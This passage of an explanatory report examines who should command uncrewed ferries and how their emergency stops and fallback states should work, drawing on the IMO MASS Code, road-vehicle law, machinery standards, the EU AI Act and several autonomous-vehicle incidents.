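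The Code covers cargo ships subject to chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and their remote operations centres. Chapter I generally applies to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) on international voyages. The Code excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. An automated ship falls under the Code only if its technology augments or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do and the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

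The central provision is paragraph 8.7.3 of Part II. Whatever the mode of operation, a human master should be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene when necessary. Neither a program nor a company can fill that role. The chapter on manning then sets out how command works:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
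- If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may hold command in turn during one voyage, but only one at any given time.
- When command passes to a control centre, within it or to another centre, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

Massterly and ASKO plan to move the captain ashore. If Norway applied to their ships the rule that keeps the master on board with other people, the captain could leave only when nobody else remained on board. The word "persons" in the rule, read literally, includes a technician who comes along to repair a pump.

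A master ashore has an active role. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The master should receive alerts at all times, including when conditions call for a departure from the plan. The company must also maintain the master's overriding authority, a long-standing principle that lets the master put safety ahead of the company's commercial wishes.

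The Code also has rules on fallback states, overrides and data logging. Under its provisions on human oversight, remote operators and crew should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene, with ample time and enough information to do so. These provisions come close to the five conditions for control in the previous section. Da Luz uses them to identify what he considers the more precise danger, a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. Unlike in a responsibility gap, there is someone to blame, but that person may have had no real chance to prevent the harm.

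### What the Code leaves open

The largest omission is liability. Da Luz notes that the Code does not settle civil or criminal liability, or determine to whom a program's actions should be attributed. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability and suggested that it might be strict for ships with higher levels of autonomy, meaning that an injured person would not need to prove fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The Code calls for software that auditors can trace to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, which would help a court identify the organisations involved but not decide which of them should pay.

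Courts therefore have to settle liability under existing law. Under the collision convention of 1910, owners generally pay in proportion to the fault of their vessels. If a vessel hits a grey kayak that went unnoticed, a court might find the fault in the cameras, in the operator's inattention or in the decision to sail in poor light, but it would have to decide without guidance from the Code.

The limits of a master's job are also unsettled. A working group discussed whether masters may delegate their duties, and the IMO committee decided that separate provisions were unnecessary for now. The manning chapter allows each ship only one master at a time but sets no limit on how many ships a master may command, leaving that to the flag state. Each ship should have its own document stating its minimum crew, ashore or afloat, and adding a second ship to a control centre may require reviewing the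 assumptions behind the original approval.

The IMO code allows a flag state to treat a remote control room as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the international watchkeeping rules can apply to remote operators. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience with such control rooms to decide this, but the working group kept the text.

IMO intends to answer such questions in an "experience-building phase", during which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise this phase, so the task passed to the committee's 112th session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). There are no decisions to report yet. The draft instructions for the session include a reporting template and a specification for a shared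 database.

The IMO expects to develop a binding code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. In the meantime, da Luz wants the trials to cover transfers of command, competing alerts from several ships and attempted overrides under time pressure. He thinks regulators may learn more from near misses than from routine voyages, because near misses show where a master can no longer use their authority.

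### Why an uncrewed ferry needs national permission

Under SOLAS, a ship that carries more than 12 passengers is a passenger ship, and any other ship is a cargo ship. The example ferry carries exactly 12, so it would be a cargo ship. The Code still doesn't cover it, because it is far too small and never leaves its harbour.

The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. If a government applied it to this ferry, the master should be on board whenever the 12 passengers are, because they count as persons on board, and the service could no longer run without crew. With a thirteenth passenger, the ferry would become a passenger ship and the Code would not apply. The Code therefore provides no way to run an uncrewed passenger ferry, so its operator has to persuade a national authority.

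#### Norway

The Norwegian Maritime Authority (Sjøfartsdirektoratet) has approved ships individually, by comparing them with conventional ones. Its circular on ships intended to sail wholly or partly without crew, *RSV 12-2020* (2020), refers to IMO's guidelines for approving alternatives and equivalents, as well as to Norwegian rules on construction, manning and watchkeeping. Under the IMO guidelines, an applicant who wants to depart from a fixed requirement must show that the alternative is at least as safe. IMO later based the MASS Code's approval process on the same guidelines.

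The circular could remain valid only until the end of 2025, so it explains the approach behind recent approvals but doesn't establish today's rules. In 2026 Norway was still deciding on ships, including Marit, one at a time.

Passenger services face a similar process. Riviera's *Regulations chase the coming wave of remote controlled vessels* counted Fjord1's four 120-metre ferries among the projects moving faster than the regulations. The ferries are being automated in stages, so the authority can judge each function while there is still a crew aboard. This gives it evidence about the machinery and navigation, but little about how passengers would fare without a crew.

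Under Norway's Ship Safety and Security Act of 2007, the company has an overall duty to ensure that the ship, its master and others working on board comply with the law.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain has rules for small uncrewed vessels, but they do not cover ferries. The third edition of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 metres, which carry no passengers or crew. For designs that the standard rules do not fit, the agency's Marine Guidance Note 664 describes a separate certification process for innovative technology. An uncrewed ferry would probably have to use this process and show that it is as safe as a crewed one.

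British law is more flexible about who counts as master. Under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, the term includes "every person (except a pilot) having command or charge of a ship". The definition does not depend on job title or on being aboard, so a remote operator in charge of the example ferry could already be its master. A passenger who presses the stop control could argue strongly that one press does not give them command or charge.

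### Two models from the road

Lawmakers who wrote rules for self-driving cars faced the same difficulty, but they had no equivalent of the centuries of law about ships' masters. Britain and Germany divided the driver's duties differently.

#### Britain: a user with immunity, or a licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The Act distinguishes two kinds of journey.

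On some journeys there is a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. This user is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorities take the matter up with the company. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the user to take over and the allotted period runs out. The user then has a driver's responsibilities again, whether or not they have touched the wheel.

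On other journeys there is no user-in-charge, and everyone in the vehicle is a passenger. The service then needs a licensed operator, an organisation with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and competent. Regulators can fine it or withdraw its licence. The Act also provides for a nominated individual within the company, who can be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information or gives false information.

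An injured person does not have to wait for this to be sorted out. Under a separate British act of 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself generally pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in operation, so there is little experience of how the immunity works. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

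#### Germany: a person with a list of duties

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, assigns each driverless vehicle a technical supervisor. This must be a human being, who can work from a distance and need not watch the vehicle continuously. The supervisor has four main duties:

- assess and approve an alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle signals that it cannot continue by itself
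- switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate what the vehicle reports about its own condition and take any safety measures required
- contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle has brought itself to a safe halt

The supervisor has less responsibility than a ship's master. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, must maintain it and ensure that someone supervises it. The manufacturer also has duties, and a public authority must approve the area where the vehicle operates. The keeper is liable for injuries even without fault, and its compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

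The table shows where each model would place responsibility if lawmakers adapted it for the example ferry.

| Model | Who would be responsible for the crossing | What it would mean on board |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | One master | The master would have to sail with the passengers |
| UK Act, with a user-in-charge | The company behind the self-driving system, until a person on board has to take over | Someone able to steer would ride along, with immunity while the ferry steered itself |
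| UK Act, without a user-in-charge | That company, plus a licensed operator responsible for dealing with problems | Everyone would be a passenger |
| German law | A supervisor with listed duties, and the ferry's keeper | The supervisor would have to contact the passengers after a halt |

Both land models protect the passenger beside the wall control better than a vague idea of "whoever is in charge" would. In Britain, a person can be the user-in-charge only if regulators authorised the vehicle's self-driving feature for use with one, and a passenger does not take on that role just by sitting near a button.

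### One commander or a licensed company?

The main argument for a named commander is that one person has authority when the vessel is in danger. A person who can turn back without asking a manager can put safety before the timetable. Coastguards and other ships also know whom to call. If command belongs only to a company, each employee may assume that someone else will decide. The tracing condition is another reason to name a person, since a company cannot meet it by itself.

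Supporters of the company model reply that the commander of an uncrewed vessel controls too little. The company chooses the software, the cameras and the number of boats that each operator watches. It can repair a fault across the whole fleet, pay compensation and lose its licence. If an operator resigns, her successor inherits the same screens and workload. A licence also gives an injured person one organisation to approach when several companies own, build and run a ferry, as with Estelle.

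Each model can fail in its own way. A named master can become a scapegoat, particularly where there is a capability gap. A company can treat fines as a running cost, or pass the work to a subcontractor with few assets. Holding the company accountable also requires a regulator that understands the technology well enough to ask difficult questions.

The loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* shows both failures in a conventional ferry. The ship capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The master could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Masters in the fleet had asked for indicator lights to show whether the doors were shut, but managers ashore had dismissed the idea. Mr Justice Sheen's official inquiry suspended the master's certificate for a year but also found serious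 fault at every level of the company.

A manslaughter prosecution of the company failed in 1990 because English law then required proof that a sufficiently senior individual was personally guilty, and the prosecution could not provide it. Parliament changed the test in 2007, and courts now look at how senior management organised a company's activities. The IMO had meanwhile introduced the International Safety Management Code, which requires shipping companies to have a safety management system and to designate a person ashore with direct access to top management.

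The master of the *Herald* was on board with full legal authority, but he lacked information that only the company could have provided. A remote master depends on the company for almost everything they know about the ship. This makes the company's licence the stronger foundation for an uncrewed ferry, but it is not enough on its own, because somebody still needs the right to refuse a departure or end a crossing when the company would rather continue.

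The two can work together if the licence requires the company to name a master for every crossing and to show that this person can do the job. In the ferry example, the company would have to convince the authority that one operator can command three boats at once before naming her master. If it could not, it would have to hire more operators or run fewer boats. If it ran the service anyway, the company would answer for the staffing, and the operator would answer only for what she did with the time and information she had.

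## What happens when a moving vessel is told to stop?

The right to end a crossing is only useful if the person who has it knows what the ferry will do next. Unlike a car, which normally stays where it brakes to a halt, a vessel may drift after it stops.

### No brakes, and sometimes no steering

A car slows down quickly because its tyres grip the road. The engineering firm Exponent calculated that one driverless taxi, travelling at 18.4 miles per hour (8.2 metres per second), could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, including the time its brakes took to respond. The taxi's operator, Cruise (2024), commissioned the analysis and later filed it with a Californian regulator. The example ferry moves at little more than a third of the taxi's speed but needs several times the distance to stop.

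A boat has no solid surface to brake against, so it slows through the resistance of the water or by running its propellers in reverse to push water forwards. The water's resistance falls roughly with the square of the boat's speed. At half speed it is only a quarter as strong, so the boat loses most of its speed early and the rest slowly.

Cutting a boat's thrust can also take away its steering. A rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it, and on a slow boat much of that flow comes from the propeller. Other boats steer by turning their thrusters, which has no effect when the thrusters are off. If the power is cut when a boat is too close to an obstacle to stop in time, the boat may therefore be unable to steer around it.

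The current also makes "stopped" ambiguous. A ferry that is still relative to the water drifts past the quay, though not past a kayak in the same current. But wind pushes a ferry with a tall cabin faster than a low kayak, and may turn the ferry side-on.

### Two ways to stop the example ferry

The example ferry travels through the water at 3 metres per second. Suppose that after a stop command its control system takes 2 seconds to respond, then uses reverse thrust to slow the ferry at a steady 0.3 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative, like the others in this calculation, and do not come from trials of a real boat. With speed v, delay d and deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

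distance = v × d + v² / (2a) = 3 × 2 + 3² / (2 × 0.3) = 6 + 15 = 21 metres

The stop takes 12 seconds. The ferry covers more than a quarter of the distance before it starts to slow.

Now suppose the stop control cuts the power instead. If drag is proportional to speed squared, the deceleration is v² / L. The length constant L depends on the boat's mass and hull shape, and is larger for a heavy, slippery boat. Here it is 20 metres. Slowing from speed v₀ to speed v then takes:

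distance = L × ln(v₀ / v) = 20 × ln(3 / 0.5) = about 36 metres

time = L × (1/v − 1/v₀) = 20 × (1/0.5 − 1/3) = about 33 seconds

The calculation ends at 0.5 metres per second because, under this formula, the ferry never quite stops. After that, it moves mainly with the current, at 30 metres a minute.

The distances change when measured against the quay:

| | Reverse thrust, until the ferry stops | Power cut, until it slows to 0.5 m/s through the water |
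|---|---|---|
| In still water | 21 m in 12 s | 36 m in 33 s |
| With a 0.5 m/s current behind it | 27 m in 14 s | 53 m in 33 s, and still passing the quay at 1 m/s |
| Against a 0.5 m/s current | 15 m in 10 s | 19 m in 33 s, after which the current carries it backwards |

In still water, both stops carry the ferry about 21 metres in the first 12 seconds, but the ferry without power is then still moving at 1.1 metres per second. The powered figure is cautious because the assumed drag alone slows the ferry at more than 0.3 metres per second squared until its speed falls to about 2.4 metres per second. If the thrusters supplied 0.3 metres per second squared on top of the drag, the ferry would stop in about 15 metres.

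The difference between the stops matters most near something fixed. If the current is behind the ferry and the moored dinghy with the child in it is 45 metres ahead, the ferry will hit the dinghy about 26 seconds after the power is cut, at 1.1 metres per second. Reverse thrust would stop the ferry relative to the quay, 18 metres short of the dinghy. If a drifting kayak were at the same distance instead, the unpowered ferry would still be 9 metres from it after 33 seconds and closing slowly, and the kayaker could probably paddle clear.

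A builder would have to measure the real values with the ferry empty and full, in different winds, before anyone could rely on such distances.

### Why cutting the power can be the worst choice

Designers of factory machinery distinguish three kinds of stop, which an international standard for electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, numbers from 0 to 2. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot manufacturer's manual, describes them in plain terms:

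- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to an orderly stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 stops the machine but leaves its drives powered.

According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. This makes sense for a saw or a press, because power drives the dangerous movement and the machine, bolted to the floor, stays in place when the power is cut.

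On a ferry, keeping the power on can also prevent an accident. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the ferry glides the long distance given in the calculation. A category 1 stop uses power to halt the ferry in 21 metres, then cuts it and leaves the ferry to drift. Only a category 2 stop, which keeps power on, can hold the ferry beside the same piece of quay. Category 2 is therefore often the safest stop afloat, although the machinery standard excludes it for emergencies.

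The reasoning behind machinery rules applies to boats even where the categories do not. *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, written by the US standards institute NIST about an older European law, says an emergency stop must end the dangerous process quickly "without creating additional hazards". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, which on a boat could include reverse thrust. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a set of notes from an equipment maker, warns users to keep people out of the danger zone while a machine coasts to a halt. A factory can fence off that zone, but kayakers can enter the ferry's, which is at least 36 metres long.

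Cutting the power is still the right response to some emergencies. The propeller has to stop at once if a swimmer is next to it, and the power must also be cut if a thruster jams at full power or a motor catches fire. A powered stop also relies on the control system, which may have failed. The ferry therefore needs both a powered stop and a separate way to cut propulsion, whoever is allowed to use them.

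### How a sudden stop hurt a passenger

Stronger reverse thrust that slowed the ferry at 1 metre per second squared would stop it in 10.5 metres instead of 21, but standing passengers would be more likely to fall.

Even seated passengers can fall. *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024), from the city transport programme Smart Columbus, describes one such fall in Columbus, Ohio, on 20 February 2020. A self-driving shuttle made by the French company EasyMile was carrying two passengers at 7.1 miles per hour, only slightly faster than the example ferry, when it stopped suddenly. One passenger slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention.

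The shuttle stopped even though there was no obstacle. EasyMile found that the steering had deviated slightly, which broke a rule in the shuttle's "safety chain", a set of conditions for safe operation, so the software stopped the shuttle. EasyMile called this "the safest response", according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). That may be true for someone in front of the shuttle, but the only person hurt in this incident was inside it.

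The US road safety regulator suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020). Before service could resume, EasyMile had to fit seat belts, add signs and spoken warnings, and give operators more training. It also adjusted the safety-chain rules to trigger fewer stops. Smart Columbus (2020) said these changes would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

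Ferries can adopt the warnings and the better-tuned rules more easily than the seat belts, which would slow passengers' escape from a sinking boat. A ferry can also match the strength of the stop to the danger. It might slow gently after a doubtful sensor reading but use full reverse thrust to avoid a swimmer ahead, even if a passenger falls as a result.

### What makes a fallback state safe

Stopping is only the beginning of a fallback state. IMO's MASS Code does not cover the example ferry, but it is a useful standard for what should follow. Under the Code, a fault in one system does not have to end the voyage. If the ferry lost one of two cameras but could still stay within its operational envelope, it would be in a "degraded state" and would not yet need a fallback state.

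Under section 8.4 of Part II, designers should plan the whole fallback response in a form that can be tested, including how the vessel enters the fallback state, stays in it safely and recovers. They should also assess the response's risks and show that it prevents the situation from getting worse for people, other ships, infrastructure and the environment. The fallback state itself should not create an intolerable risk. The vessel should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state.

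Drifting shows why this last requirement on risk matters. "Switch off and drift" is easy to define and test, and in the middle of a wide harbour it might be acceptable for a few minutes. But if there is a breakwater 60 metres down-current, the ferry will hit it in two minutes, so drifting is no longer a safe fallback state.

Depending on the risk assessment, the Code calls for more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time during normal operation. Independence is hard to achieve because different fallback states can rely on the same equipment. For example, holding position and sailing to a berth both need the battery, the thrusters and a position signal, so a single electrical fault could rule out both, while an anchor that drops under its own weight would still work.

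Under the Code, if the vessel deteriorates beyond its fallback state, the company should activate a contingency plan, such as sending a tug. If a security incident cuts communication, the vessel should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to maintain it until a secure link returns. For the example ferry, that could mean keeping 12 people safe in mid-harbour for an unknown length of time, with no operator able to reach them.

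### Hold, drift, anchor or go to a berth?

The Code leaves the choice of fallback states to the designers and their risk assessment. The table compares four options for the example ferry, using judgements based on how the boat moves, not trial results.

| Situation | Hold position | Drift | Anchor | Go to the nearest berth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | Good while power and positioning last | Acceptable for a while if there is room, though the boat may roll side-on to the waves | Good if the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds | Good if the ferry can still navigate, but it may be far |
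| Shipping lane | Poor: the ferry is an obstacle for ships that cannot turn quickly | Worst: an obstacle that cannot move aside | Poor, except to avoid something worse | Best, or at least leave the lane |
| Fire on board | Useful for turning the boat so that smoke blows clear, if the thrusters work | Poor: nobody controls where the boat or the smoke goes | Useful if thrust has failed, since rescuers can find the boat | Best if it is minutes away and firefighters can meet the boat |
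| Person overboard | Good only if the ferry stays near the person, with the propellers clear | Good close to the person, once the ferry has lost its speed | Poor: the person drifts away | Worst: it leaves the person behind |

No option is best in every row. In a shipping lane, the ferry should usually keep moving, at least until it reaches the edge. The collision regulations also require vessels to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if circumstances allow.

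If a fire breaks out on board, whether the ferry should stop or continue may depend on its distance from the berth. At its normal speed, the ferry covers 300 metres in 100 seconds. If passengers can walk ashore at the berth, continuing is probably safer than waiting for a rescue boat, provided the fire does not disable the thrusters on the way and the berth is clear of other boats.

A person overboard needs almost the opposite response. If the ferry carries on, it travels 180 metres in a minute. If it stops under power and holds its position relative to the quay, the current still carries the person 30 metres away every minute. The ferry needs to hold its position relative to the person, or come back slowly and cut its propulsion once it is close. Someone on board then has to help the person out of the water, and on an uncrewed ferry only another passenger can do that.

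Pressing the stop button on the cabin wall does not show which of these responses is needed. Choosing the right one requires sensors, a spoken message from the passenger or an operator watching the cabin.

### How the wrong fallback dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with a Nissan, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Using data that Cruise supplied, Exponent reconstructed to fractions of a second what the taxi did next.

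The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and stayed still for less than a tenth of a second. Then it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise had programmed its taxis to make an emergency stop after a more serious collision and to move to the edge of the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a less serious one. Just before the impact, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the collision system wrongly placed her at the side of the taxi instead of in front and selected the second response. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

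The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault, not because it recognised a person underneath. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either, but an attentive driver would have noticed it and would not have driven on without checking.

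Pulling over is usually sensible, as is sailing to a berth, but it was harmful here because the software moved the car without determining where the pedestrian was. A ferry could make the same mistake by hitting a swimmer, classifying the impact as driftwood and continuing to the quay. After any unexplained impact, the ferry should keep its propellers stopped until someone has checked the water, unless staying put is clearly more dangerous.

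Some researchers are trying to make the fallback depend on what is happening around the vessel. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, point out that ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, and cannot interpret a flag that means divers are below. They gave camera images to vision-language models, AI systems trained on pictures and text. The models could only keep the vessel in place or choose a short route that another program had already confirmed was over open water. An operator could take over with a joystick at any moment.

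In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the system's choices matched human judgements better than simple rules such as "keep course" or "turn to starboard" did. In scenes with a fire, it also kept the vessel further from the fire. The group tried the full sequence on the water only once, so this is early evidence. Models that answered in under 10 seconds were nearly as good at interpreting the scenes as slower ones. At 3 metres per second, though, the example ferry would cover 27 metres while waiting 9 seconds for an answer, so it would have to start slowing down before a fallback had been chosen.

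## How should an emergency stop be designed, and who should be able to press it?

A passenger who sees danger ahead has no time to work out whether the ferry should hold its position, drift or head for a berth. Much of the guidance on emergency stops is therefore about settling such questions during design, when there are months to consider them, so that anyone can press the button without thinking about what happens next.

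### The standard for machinery

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a periodic review of its emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850, in October 2025, but the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), is still current. Its main principles are:

- Priority: the stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode. It must not impair protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
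- Immediate access: the stop works at all times, and a single human action triggers it.
- Latching: the stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand. Until then, no start command has any effect on what it stopped.
- Deliberate reset: a person has to release the device intentionally.
- No automatic restart: releasing the device only makes a restart possible. Starting the machine takes a separate command.
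- Supplement only: the stop adds to guards and other safety functions and may not replace them.

The last principle limits what a ferry company can claim for its stop button. If the cameras miss grey kayaks, the company has to improve the cameras or slow the boat down, even if the cabin has a stop button.

Another clause, which matters more for passengers, requires the design to ensure that a decision to press "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should hit the button without wondering what else will stop. A passenger on the example ferry doesn't understand the boat well enough to be in control of it, but under this clause they don't need to, because the designer has already considered the effects of pressing the button. A button that only cuts the power fails this requirement wherever drifting is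 dangerous, because the person pressing it would first have to check what lies down-current.

ISO also requires the stop to work without further human action. The standard allows braking with reverse thrust, but not holding position afterwards, because that keeps the thrusters powered. A ferry builder who wants the vessel to hold position under power would have to justify the exception to the maritime authority.

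The designer must also decide how much each button stops, known in the standard as its span of control. This depends partly on what a person standing at the button can see, hear or smell. The cabin button on the ferry should stop the boat but leave the lights, radio and bilge pumps running. In the control room, the operator needs a separate, clearly marked button for each of her three ferries, because a shared button would also stop the two that were in no danger.

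### What European law means by "stop"

Under point 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the European Union's AI Act, people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This is stricter than requiring an off switch, because a ferry that loses power and drifts towards a breakwater has not halted in a safe state. However, the requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it covers only people with an oversight role. That would include the remote operator and perhaps an attendant, but not a passenger.

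Article 14 does not bind marine equipment directly. The Act divides products that already have their own EU safety laws into two lists, and marine equipment is in the second, Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. The amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 keep this arrangement, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The effect on ships is indirect, because the European Commission's *Article 105* requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for AI safety components in marine equipment. This could bring a stop function to ships, but only once the Commission writes one into a standard.

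The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* lists pleasure boats in Section A, so Article 14 can apply to a private yacht that steers itself. The article applies only if the AI is a safety component and the product needs assessment by an outside body. A manufacturer might describe the system as a convenience, and under the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI intended solely for convenience or automation has no safety function, even inside a regulated product. But under the amended Act, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, which is probably true of software that steers a boat through a busy anchorage.

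The national authority would probably decide which stop controls the example ferry needs, because the ferry is not a pleasure boat and is much smaller than the ships whose equipment international conventions mainly regulate. The authority would have little experience with uncrewed ferries, but passengers on other kinds of transport have had stop controls for over a century.

### Trains: a request that becomes a stop

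On older trains, pulling the alarm handle applied the brakes wherever the train was. That is dangerous if a carriage is on fire in a tunnel, because passengers would have to climb down into the smoke. Regulation 1302/2014, the EU's technical specification for new passenger trains, therefore makes the handle's effect depend on where the train is.

If the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver cannot cancel them until the train has stopped. Elsewhere, the driver has 10 seconds, give or take one, to acknowledge the alarm before the train brakes automatically, and can still cancel the braking after it begins. A driver who acknowledges the alarm can talk to the person who raised it and carry on to a better place to stop.

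The platform exception exists because a door may have trapped someone's coat or arm, and a few seconds' delay could kill them. It ends once part of the train has left the platform. If the train cannot detect this, the exception ends at about 15 kilometres per hour or after about 100 metres, whichever comes first.

A ferry could copy most of this. The passenger's signal leads to a stop unless a qualified person decides otherwise, so an inattentive driver cannot block it by failing to respond. But a ferry's operator is less well placed than a train driver to make that decision, because the driver has one train and is already looking at the track, while the operator may be watching another boat when the alarm sounds.

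### Lifts: from a switch to a voice

Many passenger lifts once had a stop switch on the control panel. When lifts had open gates, the switch let a passenger stop the lift if a hand or a bag caught on the shaft wall. Solid doors with interlocks removed most of that danger, and the switch then did more harm than good. Children pressed it for fun, and an attacker could use it to trap someone between floors.

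The American lift code now allows a stop switch inside an ordinary enclosed passenger lift only if the switch needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. European standards put stop switches in the pit and on the roof of the lift car, where maintenance workers need them. For passengers, the EU's lifts directive requires a two-way voice link to a rescue service.

This history supports giving ferry passengers a way to call for help, but it does not justify removing their stop control. Lift designers could remove the switch because the doors already prevented the hazard that passengers used it for. Lift passengers, travelling in an empty shaft, can also rarely see a danger that the machinery has failed to detect, whereas a ferry passenger at the window may be the first to notice a kayak or swimmer in the harbour.

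### Small boats: a stop that needs no decision

American motorboats have a different kind of stop control, an engine cut-off switch connected to the person at the helm by a lanyard or a wireless fob. The engine stops if that person falls overboard. Without the switch, the empty boat can circle back and hit the person with its propeller. Since April 2021, federal law has required operators of recreational boats under 26 feet (7.9 metres) to use the switch, if the boat has one, when running at speed. Boats with the main helm inside an enclosed cabin are exempt.

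Congress first required builders to fit the switches and only later required operators to use them, which suggests that many people left the lanyard unclipped. If a safety control takes effort on every trip, people will often not be using it in an emergency.

The switch also protects only the person wearing the link. If a passenger falls in, the engine keeps running until someone notices. The example ferry has no helmsman to wear a link, and its 12 passengers would not put up with wearing one each. A passenger who falls in cannot reach the button on the cabin wall, and the others may not notice the fall. Door sensors and cameras should therefore stop the ferry automatically when someone goes overboard.

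### What robotaxi passengers can press

Robotaxis are the closest existing parallel to the ferry because they carry untrained passengers with no driver. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its passengers can press "pull over" on the cabin screen or in the phone app, and the car then looks for a suitable place to stop, which may be some distance ahead. Another button connects them to a support agent. Neither control stops the car at once, so in the terms used for vessels, the first is a stop request and the second is a call for help.

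Waymo's "pull over" button relies on the car's software to choose where to stop. This usually suits a road, since a car that stops dead in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, but it works less well when the software itself is misbehaving. In December 2024, a Waymo car in Arizona drove repeatedly round a car park with a passenger who was trying to catch a flight, and kept circling while he was on the phone to a support agent. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said he was delayed by about five minutes. But the problem was the car's choice of route, which is made by the same software the button relies on. A ferry's emergency stop should therefore not depend on the program that plans the crossing.

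Stopping can also put a passenger in danger. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and harassed the woman inside. The car stayed stopped to avoid hitting them. On the ferry, the threat could come from another passenger, and a halt in mid-harbour would leave the victim trapped on board with the attacker. The victim needs a way to reach the operator and have the ferry continue to the quay.

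### Why people hesitate to press

An emergency stop is only useful if people are willing to press it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because an interruption can be costly and a restart slow, so they let the process run or find a way around it. As an alternative, he proposes an "intervention", which changes what the system does for a limited time while leaving it active in the background, ready to resume.

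One of his examples is the automatic brake in lorries. When a car joins a motorway close in front of a lorry, the system may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers switch it off beforehand and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system briefly, then restored it and notified the driver, would mean drivers didn't have to remember. In another, a driver sees small children approaching a car that is parking itself and pauses it until they have passed.

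Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they demand. A simple pause is the lowest. At the second level the user takes over detailed control, and at the third they change a rule or threshold for a while. Higher levels involve experiments, delayed effects and interacting processes. Passengers on the ferry could manage a pause, but steering by hand or temporarily doubling the distance the boat keeps from kayaks is work for the operator.

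The argument is plausible, but Herrmann has not tested it. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, and he acknowledges that no empirical studies have yet established what such an interface requires. He has found isolated examples, such as the party mode on a heating system, but no complete interface to study. Laboratory experiments are also difficult, because people intervene in response to exceptional events that researchers can't easily reproduce.

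His proposal also conflicts with ISO 13850 on one point. In his design, an intervention ends after a set time or event and the system then resumes automatically, whereas under the standard an emergency stop must never lead to an automatic restart. Automatic resumption is convenient in a heating system, but if a passenger pauses the ferry because a swimmer is ahead, a timer that restarts the propellers after 30 seconds could kill the swimmer. The ferry can borrow the idea of an easy, reversible pause, but a person should decide when it ends.

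### Missed use against false alarms

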